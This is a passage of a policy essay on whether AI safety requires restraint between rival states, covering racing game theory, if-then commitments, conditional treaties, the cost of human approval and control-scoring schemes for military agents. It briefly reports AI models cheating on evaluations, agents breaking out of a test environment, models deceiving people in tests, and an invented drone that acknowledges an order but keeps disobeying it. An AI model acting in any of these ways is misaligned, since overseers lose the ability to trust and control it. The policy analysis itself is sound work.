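General-purpose models are also hard to certify. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and Khlaaf and Myers West point out that no standard test exists for vehicles in general. They see no reason to think that a model's scores on puzzles show how it would perform in command and control. Models have become much more capable since Khlaaf and Myers West wrote, but METR's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a record rate suggests that predictability hasn't improved as much.

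Khlaaf and Myers West also give the best reply to the claim that such standards weaken a state. The standards exist partly to ensure that military equipment works. The United States set strict risk limits for nuclear systems during its arms race with the Soviet Union, and Khlaaf and Myers West credit this effort with helping it gain its technological advantage. A targeting model that is often wrong has little military value, so a military gives up little by rejecting it.

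The reply is weaker for an agent that usually works very well but occasionally fails badly. A wartime commander might prefer such an agent to a slow human staff even if it could never pass the highest level. The standard would then reduce capability, but only in the field, because a rule about what may enter service doesn't stop the air force from training a stronger model and keeping it in the laboratory.

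### Why a careless developer is faster

The fourth argument, as Rendall and colleagues state it, is that building AGI without regard for its safety is faster and easier than building it safely. They don't measure the difference, but some version of the claim is almost certainly true. A developer that cares only about speed can adopt every safety practice that speeds it up and skip the rest, so it should never be slower than an equally skilled developer that has to adopt them all.

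The strength of this view depends on how much faster a careless developer is than a safe one. A careless developer saves no time by skipping practices that cause no delay, and it would keep a method such as RLHF because the method makes a model more useful. It gains only by skipping practices that slow it down, such as months of testing or keeping a finished model out of use. A safe developer is therefore slower if safety depends mostly on these practices, but if they contribute little to safety, the gap is small and the view is much weaker.

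A race makes even a small gap matter. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to divert money and time from safety research, encourage secrecy, and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on the research they both need. Even developers that try to be responsible will disagree about what is safe, so the least cautious one may decide the outcome for everyone. A 2020 survey they cite found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

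One objection is that a careless state could catch up while a careful one pauses. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. Limits on computing power wouldn't prevent this indefinitely, because algorithms also improve. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a rogue developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years if the leader made no progress. The estimate's uncertainty range is 5 to 14 months, which would make the catch-up time between about a year and a half and nearly four years. Carlsmith expects a general pause to slow algorithmic progress, though automated research could speed it up.

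Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote an influential series of essays on AI in 2024, concluded that the United States should race to build up a lead and then use part of it for safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt that this would work. They argue that China might attack before it lost the race, and that an American government that won might not use its lead for safety.

Carlsmith suggests that the incentive to race may be weaker than people assume. In an example with made-up numbers, humanity has a 50% chance of extinction if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. If the rival is racing, you have reason to race as well. If it is going slowly, racing would add 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, which is probably not worth the power you might gain. Both countries could prefer to go slowly as long as each expected the other to do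 the same. This no longer holds if one government doesn't believe in the danger, since it would race whatever the other did.

The fear that a careless rival will catch up is a reason not to practise restraint alone, but it is not a reason to doubt that safety requires restraint. The fear makes sense only if being careful slows a developer down, so anyone who raises it has accepted most of the view.

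### From a halt to a slower pace

People who hold this view disagree widely about how much restraint safety requires. At the strict end, Scher and colleagues proposed an agreement in November 2025 under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop progress towards superintelligence. Its limits on training depend on the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that go into a model:

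- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. That is a severe cap, since DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much.
- Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP requires approval and monitoring, and developers may use only approved methods.
- Smaller training runs need no permission.

The agreement would require anyone with more than 16 top-end AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to keep them in monitored facilities. It would also ban research that could lead to more capable general AI or make the agreement harder to verify. People could still use existing models and develop specialised ones, such as those for self-driving cars.

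The research ban is the most unusual part, and Scher and colleagues say they dislike it. They include it because algorithmic progress has cut the computing needed for a given capability about threefold each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take under 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could train it without permission.

The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once, for example, alignment researchers have a record of success going back years, experts agree that the methods work, governments can control misuse, and a globally monitored project is ready to proceed carefully.

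The open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, is much milder. It asks the American government to support international work on the technology and institutions that countries would need to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning the use of AI to build better AI. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatories from AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The letter proposes no cap or date. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the tools are for slowing down "if it ever becomes necessary". The blogger Zvi stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the letter doesn't call for a change of pace now.

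Signing such a letter commits someone only to the view that safety might come to require restraint, not to the view that safety is restraint. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who usually champions acceleration, said something similar after his company's agents broke out of a test environment. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development."

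Amodei went further in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, which asked for a slower pace but not a halt. According to the news agency ANI, he called for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others. His earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, gave part of the motive when it compared AI and political institutions to Tolkien's Hobbits trying to hurry a tree that takes a day to say hello.

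### What waiting costs

Someone can accept that safety means waiting and still think that a long wait is a mistake. Carlsmith discusses a 2026 analysis by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who considers only the interests of people alive today. If safe superintelligence would greatly extend their lives, each year of delay means that some of them die before they can benefit. Bostrom concludes that they would usually gain from a delay of a few years at most, even if superintelligence would initially be almost certain to kill them. The best length of delay depends mainly on how quickly waiting lowers the risk.

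Carlsmith applies the same reasoning to humanity as a whole. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at roughly 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence would eliminate both, another year's delay is worth it if it cuts the risk from superintelligence by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point.

Suppose a year of safety work cuts the risk from 20% to 18%. By Carlsmith's figures, that reduction is well worth a year's delay. Later, another year might cut the risk only from 5% to 4.5%. That half point is less than the 0.75% of people who would die during the delay, but more than the 0.1% risk to humanity, so whether to wait depends on how much weight one gives to future generations. Bostrom puts the yearly risk of death at 2.5%, in which case even the first delay would leave people alive today worse off. Carlsmith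 thinks that figure is too high.

He gives great weight to future generations and concludes that an ideally coordinated world would slow down for several years. But he criticises advocates who want restraint even when the risk is 1% or less, or who would lift it only after something like a formal proof of safety. The conditions in the MIRI agreement have a similar problem, since experts might not reach a consensus until decades after most of the risk had gone. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody knows how hard alignment is, so governments should prepare for a long halt, which they can shorten later.

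Carlsmith adds two drawbacks that matter more to rival states. Restraint could cause democracies to lose their lead over authoritarian governments, and enforcing it worldwide could concentrate a dangerous amount of power. For an air force, restraint also has a simpler drawback, because the old patrol agent it keeps flying while it checks the new one may be the less reliable of the two.

### What an honest certificate would declare

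If the view is right, an honest safety certificate amounts to a declaration of restraint. Besides listing safety practices, it has to state the conditions under which they keep the agent under control, and those conditions are limits on capability. If a weaker model checks the patrol agent's orders, the certificate has to state how capable the agent can become before the checker stops being reliable. If testing takes nine months, the air force is promising to keep each new agent out of service for that long. If the evidence covers only patrols over the country's own territory, the certificate can't cover any other use of the agent.

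The air force would notice this as soon as its engineers finished a better agent. It would have to hold the agent back or let the certificate lapse, and the rival could infer from a lapse that the air force had something new. A state that rejects capability limits because they would slow it down or expose its plans has the same reasons to reject this certificate. It might still agree to certify easy practices such as keeping logs, but on this view those practices leave most of the danger in place.

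Unlike a fixed cap such as MIRI's, the limit in such a certificate rises as safety work succeeds, so a state can earn a higher limit through its own engineering. Two air forces could hold identical certificates and have very different limits, so holding the same certificate would do little to reassure the weaker one.

Some of the arguments also support weaker conclusions than others. Engineering standards limit what a state deploys, not what it develops. Risk evaluation requires only that a state be ready to stop. A certificate based only on those two arguments would be a promise to keep an agent out of service if it failed its tests. An air force whose agents kept passing could sign it without giving up any capability at the time, but the promise would be worth nothing to a neighbouring state unless the air force really would ground an agent that failed.

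## The view that it depends on how far capability has outrun safety

Some people think the amount of restraint that safety requires depends on how far capability has got ahead of it. On this view, a state needs no restraint while its AI stays within its safety range, but it has to hold back any system that would fall outside that range. Similarly, a promise to ground any agent that fails its tests becomes burdensome only when one fails.

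On this view, people who separate safety from restraint and people who equate them are describing different situations. An inspectorate can certify an agent that plans single patrols without asking what the air force might build next, but it would have to refuse or limit a certificate for a regional planner that officers can't reliably stop. Two rivals could also be in different situations at the same time, so requiring the same certificate of both might deprive only one of them of its best system.

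### Rules that take effect at a threshold

The usual policy form of this view is an if-then commitment. Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, describes it as a rule that if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place and will delay deployment or development until they are ready. His main example of X, which he calls a tripwire, concerns misuse. It is the ability to talk a novice through building a chemical or biological weapon. A developer could deploy a model with this ability only if determined users would reliably fail to get that help from it.

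An air force could write a similar rule for loss of control. An agent that can get hold of accounts nobody gave it would not be allowed to connect to the drone network until engineers have shown they can shut off every account it might use.

Karnofsky sees these rules as a compromise between people who expect dangerous capabilities soon and people who expect them much later or never. The sceptics can accept the rules because they expect them to require little more than testing. The rules also help developers plan, since a developer that expects to reach a tripwire in two years knows when its safeguards have to be ready. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all published frameworks of roughly this kind by 2024, though companies have since revised theirs.

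The rule appeals to rival states because neither has to accept a cap today. But from the start the rule includes a promise to delay, so a state that signs has already accepted restraint in principle.

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would apply the idea between states. It would rely on AI safety institutes, the public bodies that several governments have set up to test advanced models, and would work roughly as follows:

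- The institutes set a threshold for the amount of computing that goes into a model, and revise it over time. A model above the threshold is not banned, but it comes under scrutiny.
- Institutes or other public bodies test these models at intervals during development, with some access to their inner workings. They may also ask the developer for a safety case.
- If the institutes find that a model poses an unacceptable risk, including a risk of loss of control, the states in the treaty ensure that its development pauses.
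- Auditors check each developer's security and risk management, while governments track AI chips and allow inspections of data centres.

The treaty would ideally cover military models as well as civilian ones, and Scholefield and colleagues think it would only work if both the United States and China took part.

The treaty fits Carlsmith's preference for conditions at every stage over a single pause. He doubts that a pause lasting decades would hold, because a new government might withdraw and secret research on algorithms is hard to detect. If the pause collapsed with nothing else in place, the race would resume, whereas standing conditions would still apply to each new system. He also thinks that states would be more willing to join an agreement that lets them resume development.

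He would let the conditions change with circumstances. If projects outside the agreement were catching up, its members might have to accept more risk. This is sensible, but the standard for a safe agent would then depend partly on what other countries were doing. An inspectorate might pass an agent this year that it would have failed last year, even though nobody had learned anything new about it.

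### When states would hold back unasked

A threshold rule will hold between rivals only if each wants to obey it once the threshold is reached. They might want to if, as in Carlsmith's hypothetical example, the risk of extinction is 50% if a country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly.

The country's choice also depends on how much it values each outcome in which humanity survives. Suppose it gives a world led by itself a value of 100, a world led by its rival 40, a world in which they share power 70, and extinction 0. If only this country rushes, it has a 50% chance of a world worth 100, for an expected value of 50. If only the rival rushes, the country has a 40% chance of a world worth 40, or 16. If both go slowly, it has a 90% chance of a world worth 70, or 63. If both rush and each is equally likely to win, the expected value is the average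 of 50 and 16, or 33.

| | Rival goes slowly | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **This country goes slowly** | 63 | 16 |
| **This country rushes** | 50 | 33 |

The country does best to go slowly if it expects its rival to go slowly, and to rush if it expects its rival to rush. If the same is true for the rival, then both going slowly and both rushing are stable outcomes, and both countries prefer the first. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by rushing whatever the other does, so both rush even though both would prefer that both go slowly.

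Fairly small changes would turn this stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. If the country valued shared power at 50 instead of 70, going slowly together would be worth only 45, and it would rush even if it fully trusted its rival. The same would happen if going slowly together reduced the risk of extinction only to 30%, because it would then be worth 49.

The change can also go the other way. Carlsmith notes that if both countries rush, the second project may add to the risk created by the first. In the extreme case, both build superintelligence, each project has an independent chance of causing extinction, and humanity has only a 20% chance of surviving. If the country values survival in that case at 70, rushing against a rushing rival is worth 14, less than the 16 it would get by staying out, so it should go slowly whatever the rival does.

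Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a similar conclusion from the assumption behind the usual argument for racing, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. A system that could overwhelm any military would also be disastrous for the state that built it if that state lost control of it. They conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", or stag hunt, in which each state would hold back if it were confident that the other would too.

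### A model in which safety can catch up

Carlsmith's example has only one decision. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (September 2026) models a race in which two firms can change speed at any time. Amodei's call to pace the frontier prompted its publication.

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (as fast as it can go). The capability frontier is the level the more advanced firm has reached. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of alignment research, rises at a constant rate g, between 0 and 1, that the firms can't change.

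There is no risk of disaster while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a hazard, which is the yearly rate at which a disaster may strike and permanently end their profits. The hazard may grow as the frontier moves further above the threshold. To compare races with different patterns of risk, Fudenberg and Koh use the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold as valuable as it is under the actual pattern.

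A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate α, while its rival's progress lowers it at a smaller rate β. If both race, profits grow at α - β a year. If both pace, moving up together with the safety threshold, profits grow at g(α - β). Pacing therefore lowers growth by (1 - g)(α - β) a year but avoids the hazard. A firm does at least as well by pacing as by racing when the effective hazard is at least that large.

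Suppose g is 0.5, α is 0.10 and β is 0.06. Racing then raises profits by 4% a year and pacing by 2%, so the cutoff is 0.02, or roughly a 2% chance of disaster each year. If the firms discount future profits at 10% a year and the hazard is 3%, pacing is worth 12.5 times the current year's profit and racing about 11.1 times. At a hazard of 1%, racing is worth more than pacing, at about 14.3 times the current year's profit.

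Even at 3%, though, a firm can't get the benefits of pacing by slowing down alone. If it is ahead and its rival keeps racing, it lowers the risk only until the rival catches up. Meanwhile it gives up (1 - g)α of growth, or 5% a year here, because its rival's progress hurts it either way. The hazard has to be above 5% before slowing down alone is worthwhile. With these numbers, the model gives three regions:

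- **Below 2% a year**, both firms race, and they can't sustain permanent pacing.
- **Between 2% and 5%**, racing and pacing are both equilibria, meaning that neither firm gains by departing from either one alone. The firms prefer pacing, but if each expects the other to race, both race.
- **Above 5%**, pacing is still an equilibrium and all-out racing no longer is, because a leading firm gains by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never slows.

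The middle region is a stag hunt. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples from that region, the rival races throughout, and a leader that slows down until the rival catches up ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had kept racing. That small loss is enough to make the leader race.

Restraint requires less sacrifice when safety research is faster. If g rises to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.8% and 2%, so all-out racing is no longer an equilibrium at a hazard of 3%.

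The conditional view calls for more restraint as the gap grows, but in the model, firms become unwilling to pause once the gap is large enough. A pause does not remove the risk from capability that already exists, so the firms stay in danger until the threshold catches up. With g at 0.5, each year of racing past the threshold takes a year of pausing to make up. If the hazard is a constant 3%, two firms that are level with each other will wait at most about 2.6 years, so they prefer to keep racing once they have raced past the threshold for longer than that.

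A military can revoke a dangerous agent's permissions, which immediately reduces the military's fielded capability even though the AI model still exists. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model have no such option, and their capability never goes down, so a late retreat should be easier for a military than for them.

Fudenberg and Koh write about profit-maximising firms and say only that their results "might" also apply to competition between the United States and China. States differ from these firms in at least two ways. A state would lose far more than profits in a disaster, which should make it more willing to pace. But armed forces also care a great deal about relative capability, so in the model β is nearly as large as α. If β is 0.09 in the example, the lower cutoff falls to 0.5% while the upper one stays at 5%. Two militaries would then prefer joint pacing at almost any serious level of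 risk, but mistrust could still keep them racing over most of that range.

### Who decides that the threshold has been passed

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms can see the safety threshold, but in reality somebody has to decide where it is. The nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory first proposed the Conditional AI Safety Treaty in TIME in November 2024. Otto (2024) explains in *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty (linkpost TIME)* that the AI safety institutes would decide when AI was too close to loss of control. A reader objected that this left the institutes to work out the crucial details later. Otto accepted that others still had to fill in a lot, including when to pause.

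The institutes don't yet have the means to decide. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute as saying that evaluations cannot currently serve as "certification". Most tests for dangerous capabilities are easier than the task that would cause harm. A model that does badly on one probably can't do the harmful task, but doing well doesn't show that it can. The tests therefore become less useful as models improve and the answer starts to matter, so the institutes will need harder ones.

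Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, suggests preparing "limit evals", the hardest tests that are practical to run. If a model passes one, the developer should assume that the model may well have the dangerous capability. He accepts that the choice of tripwires will depend heavily on judgement calls. Five of his six candidates mainly concern misuse, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. The sixth, automating AI research itself, bears more closely on loss of control. The safeguard he lists against AI that seeks power for itself is a strong plan for avoiding, detecting or countering such behaviour, but he says the science behind such plans is young. So for loss of control, both the tripwire and the safeguard in the if-then rule are still uncertain.

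The treaty also leaves the burden of proof unclear. Scholefield and colleagues write that the institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but they call for a pause if the institutes determine that it does. An institute might be unable to establish whether the risk is acceptable. If development continues in that case, a state has a reason not to search thoroughly for danger. If it stops, work on almost any advanced military agent might have to pause, since nobody can yet prove that such an agent is safe.

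The answer also depends on how much risk counts as unacceptable. Otto gives the example of allowing a general AI system if its developer can show that the risk of loss of control is below 0.002% a year, the standard he cites for nuclear reactors. The firms in the worked example would prefer racing to pacing until the hazard reached 2%, a thousand times higher. States should be more cautious than those firms, but a treaty as strict as Otto's example might still require restraint long before its members wanted it.

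Rivals would also have to settle whose institute decides. Scholefield and colleagues note that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country, so institutes would have to accept each other's results. Each government would then be judging its own military models. Carlsmith explains why a joint body might not solve the problem. To approve an American system, it would have to read a safety case containing American secrets, and if some of its staff worked for China, the United States would expect those secrets to leak. He thinks secrecy is much easier to handle inside one country, where a regulator can keep each company's secrets from its competitors.

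An if-then rule works well for a government that doubts only that dangerous capabilities will arrive soon, because the rule does nothing until they arrive. But a government might expect those capabilities and still think that its officers could easily control them. It could sign the same rule, choose tests that its agents would always pass, and so never find that a threshold had been crossed. In Carlsmith's example, if a government thinks the risk of extinction is 1% whatever anyone does, it values rushing against a slow rival at 99 and both going slowly at only about 69. It will rush, and a rival that knows this has reason to rush too.

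Even a sincere government may change its threshold for stopping. An if-then rule written in 2020 might well have made deceptive behaviour by AI a reason to stop. When models later deceived people in tests, developers mostly carried on, partly because the models still seemed too weak to do catastrophic harm. That may have been reasonable, but a rival can't easily tell whether such a change is sensible or just an excuse.

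### Reassurance in the middle region

How much a certificate could help depends on which of the three regions two states are in. If both think the hazard is low enough to make racing worthwhile even against a rival that paces, proof that the other is pacing won't stop them. If the hazard is so high that a leading state would slow down on its own, the certificate is less necessary. In the middle region, each state's choice depends on what it believes about the other, so the right information could change what both do.

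Katzke and Futerman illustrate how much reassurance might be enough. In their example, the United States thinks that if it builds superintelligence, there is a 10% chance it will lose control of it. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which the United States regards as equally disastrous whether China keeps control or not. The United States therefore builds it. If inspections persuaded the United States that the chance of China going ahead was only 5%, it would hold back. The inspections would not have to change what either country wants or remove all doubt.

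A certificate that listed only logs and shutdown switches would do little to lower the 20%, because China could have all of these and still be racing. To lower it much, the certificate would have to confirm that China tests its most capable systems, including those it has not put into use, and holds back any that fail. The United States could then learn whether China was pacing, which is the part of a restraint declaration that matters most here, without the certificate declaring a level of capability or setting a fixed cap. Fudenberg and Koh show that firms in the middle region can keep pacing if each promises to race once it sees the other stop, though hidden capabilities make this harder.

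Shared tests could also help two governments agree on which region they are in. In the worked example, if one puts the hazard at 1% and the other at 3%, the first will race and the second will have little choice but to follow. If the first government came to accept the 3% figure because of a test both trusted, both would prefer to pace. Running such tests early would help, because once both governments have raced past the threshold for more than about 2.6 years in that example, they would keep racing even if they trusted each other completely.

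## How much capability is lost by limiting autonomy and access

People who think safety amounts to restraint often point to two ordinary practices: requiring a person to approve an AI system's actions, and denying the system things such as internet access or control of equipment. An air force that wanted a certificate for its patrol agent would probably need both, so the capability lost to these limits matters even if the agent never fails a test.

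Both limits lower the agent's fielded capability and leave its underlying capability unchanged. How much the air force loses depends on the task.

### What the two limits take away

Requiring human approval slows an agent down, and the faster the agent works, the greater the proportional slowdown. If an agent needs an hour to plan a patrol and an officer needs two minutes to approve the plan, approval adds about 3% to the time. If the agent can reroute a drone in two seconds, the same two-minute wait makes each change take 61 times as long.

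Requiring human approval also limits how much the agent can do. An officer who spends two minutes on each order can approve 30 an hour, enough for ten drones that each need a new order every 20 minutes. A hundred drones that each need one every five minutes would require 1,200 approvals an hour, or 40 officers working without a break. The air force could assign that many officers, issue orders less often, or let one officer approve orders without reading them.

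Withholding an affordance prevents an AI from doing some tasks and does not affect others. Without authority over the drone network, the patrol agent can still plan at full speed, but a person has to enter the orders. The air force loses nothing by withholding an affordance the task never needed, such as a patrol agent's access to the payroll system. Security engineers use the term "principle of least privilege" for giving each program only the access its job requires.

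### Human review in a software company

Software companies provide some of the best evidence on how much is lost by requiring approval. A programmer usually submits a change as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it is merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

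Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The company didn't slow down to let reviewers catch up, and the share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

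These figures allow a rough estimate of how much a strict approval rule would have reduced the volume of pull requests. If people had reviewed the same number of pull requests, but the company had required human review for 89% of them, as before, volume could have grown about 2.4 times instead of 3.1, a loss of nearly a quarter. If the company had required written comments on 39%, also the earlier share, volume could have grown only about 1.7 times, a loss of almost half. Hiring more reviewers would have reduced these losses.

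It is less clear what the company lost by reviewing less. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes, and He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. They warn that their measures do not capture many defects, outages and hard-to-maintain code. They also chose an unusually favourable case, a company with no limit on spending on AI tools, so most organisations would probably gain less.

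Some developers want to remove the bottleneck by removing the human reviewers. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Others think people should stay accountable at every step. Automated review may help less than its supporters expect. In the paper's survey, developers who had adopted it were no less likely to have trouble keeping up than those who had not.

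He and colleagues also found that developers' output rose by only about 12% when they first used AI tools, and doubled after about nine months. Better models may explain part of this increase, and productive developers may use AI more. But if armed forces learn in a similar way, an air force that has always approved every order will need months of practice before it gets the most from an unrestricted agent. Its rival would then have longer to respond, even though the air force could change the agent's permissions in minutes.

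### Steering an agent and approving its requests

Requiring human involvement sacrifices little capability when the agent needs human help anyway. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers the coding agents that the company's own researchers use. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Some of those agents might have succeeded alone, but OpenAI says they still require significant steering. People also set the research priorities, and high-level planning makes up a tiny share of what the agents write, so OpenAI would lose almost no capability at present by reserving such planning for people.

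Each person has more agents to watch, though. Before June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for less total time than its research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 workdays for each human workday. A researcher who only supervised could then spend about two and a half hours on each eight hours of agent work, and less if the number of agents kept growing.

Even people who have time to check may stop checking. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its requests for permission. Most requests are probably harmless, so careful users would approve most of them too. But in a study that Anthropic commissioned, paid testers each received one clearly dangerous request among the ordinary ones. They refused it about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more requests.

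Users who no longer had to answer these requests produced about 25% more pull requests. If having to answer the requests caused the whole difference, it had been reducing users' output by about a fifth while providing very little protection. The figure comes from a company promoting the feature, and the users who chose it may have been more productive to begin with.

Users look much harder at plans than at individual actions, and reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. The air force would therefore probably do better to have an officer approve each night's patrol plan than each turn of each drone, since it would lose less time and the officer would be more likely to notice a mistake. But the agent might not follow an approved plan, so the air force would also have to withhold any access or authority the plan doesn't require, such as the authority to send a drone across the border.

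### What American policy requires

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon reissued in 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) quotes the directive's central requirement, that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force."

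The directive requires realistic testing but doesn't require a person to approve each shot. Senior officials have to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Weapons exempt from this review include supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles against attacks too sudden or too numerous for people to handle one at a time.

The Pentagon would want this exemption because human approval can be too slow to stop an attack. A missile flying at 300 metres a second arrives 90 seconds after a ship detects it 27 kilometres away. If ten such missiles arrive together and an officer takes ten seconds to approve each interception, the last approval comes ten seconds too late.

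The ship can operate without these approvals partly because its defensive system can take so few actions. The system can fire at approaching objects, but it can't plan a campaign or log in to another network. Narrow access can therefore partly replace approval, so a state has some choice about which limit to accept.

In June 2026, President Trump ordered an update of the directive to reflect advances in AI. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the memorandum ordering the update also calls for both faster adoption of AI and systems that are "steerable and controllable". In late July, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) still argued for updated definitions, on the grounds that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

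NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets in April 2026 without announcing it. The revised doctrine describes humans initiating actions today and AI initiating them in the future while humans monitor. It says the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human "is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". Both statements can be true, since the official was describing the present and the doctrine is partly about the future.

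The Pentagon is also reorganising around autonomy. Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service will set up its own component of the new command. A military building such a command is unlikely to regard a general limit on autonomy as a minor safety measure.

### Limits that tighten as control weakens

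There may be a middle way between approving everything and approving nothing. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes scoring how well people control a group of military agents at each moment, and restricting the agents only when the score falls. The score runs from 0 to 1 and equals the lowest of six measures. These include how much an agent changes its behaviour when an officer corrects it and how recently it reported its state and plans.

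Above 0.8, the mission continues normally. Between 0.4 and 0.6, the agents may take only reversible actions. Below 0.2, they stop acting autonomously and take a safe action the operators chose in advance, such as returning to base. Software outside the agents enforces the tighter limits, so the agents can't simply decide to ignore them.

Sahoo would also give each agent a budget for irreversible actions. A database lookup uses none of it, while transmitting an authorisation to release a weapon uses one full point. When the agent has used up the budget its commander set, it has to stop and ask. This saves the commander from approving routine steps, but it doesn't guarantee that the commander approves every strike. With a budget of five points, an agent could transmit five authorisations before it had to ask.

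In an invented scenario, eight surveillance drones are watching a river crossing when an enemy feeds them false sensor data about a valuable target. The commander tells them to disregard the target. One drone acknowledges the order but keeps monitoring mainly that area. The score drops to 0.58, and all eight drones may take only reversible actions for about five minutes. This barely limits a surveillance mission, because watching a river is reversible, but on a bombing mission the target could escape in that time.

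The scenario also shows how an enemy could use the safety system against its operators. Sahoo calls this "denial-of-governance" and suggests hiding the exact thresholds and varying them, but considers the problem underexplored. An agent that misses a check-in is limited to reversible actions, so an enemy could also stop a whole formation from attacking by jamming the radio.

For international use, Sahoo proposes a minimum score for conventional operations and a ban on autonomy for AI agents in nuclear decisions. The minimum score could reduce capability very little if well-run missions rarely fell below it, but nobody knows how often they would, because the six measures still need calibration on real systems.

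### Jamming and the last seconds of an attack

Jamming already gives armed forces a reason to make weapons more autonomous. In Ukraine, both sides steer small attack drones by radio and try to jam each other's signals, so a drone can lose its link just before it reaches the target. With autonomous terminal guidance, the operator picks the target while the link still works, and software steers the drone for the last stretch. A person still approves the attack but cannot call it off in the final seconds.

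As a hypothetical example, suppose that ten drones attack, jamming cuts the link to seven of them, and the other three hit. Without terminal guidance, all seven jammed drones miss. With it, half of them hit on average, which brings the total to 6.5. A rule that an operator must be able to cancel every attack until impact would forbid terminal guidance for the jammed drones, and so reduce the average number of hits from 6.5 to 3.

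The loss is smaller if engineers can protect the link. Both sides in Ukraine also fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't affect, so the operator can stay in control until the end of the flight. The cable adds weight, limits range and can snag or break, so the air force would still lose some capability by keeping a person in control, but less than it would with a radio link.

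### A nuclear promise and a contract dispute

The United States and China may have given up nothing they wanted when they agreed in November 2024 to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already committed to human control in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, and few leaders would want to hand this decision to a machine. Leaders also have some time to think, since a missile takes about half an hour to fly between continents. A state with submarines that would survive the attack can wait even longer to decide.

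A state that feared losing its whole arsenal in a first strike would lose more capability by making the promise, because it might have to decide within minutes. The other part of the agreement, which Bucknall and colleagues describe as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, could also take away more capability if read strictly, because it might rule out software that only sorts warning data for officers.

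By contrast, Anthropic and the Pentagon clashed in 2026 over limits on military use of the company's technology. According to the Associated Press, Anthropic wanted its contract to guarantee that the military would not use the technology in fully autonomous weapons or for surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the company had to allow any use the Pentagon deemed lawful. Trump then tried to stop all federal agencies from using Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. Hegseth tried to label the company a supply chain risk, a designation meant to protect national security systems from sabotage by foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued, and the dispute was still unresolved in June. Anthropic signed the White House accord in September, but the accord dealt with companies' internal controls.

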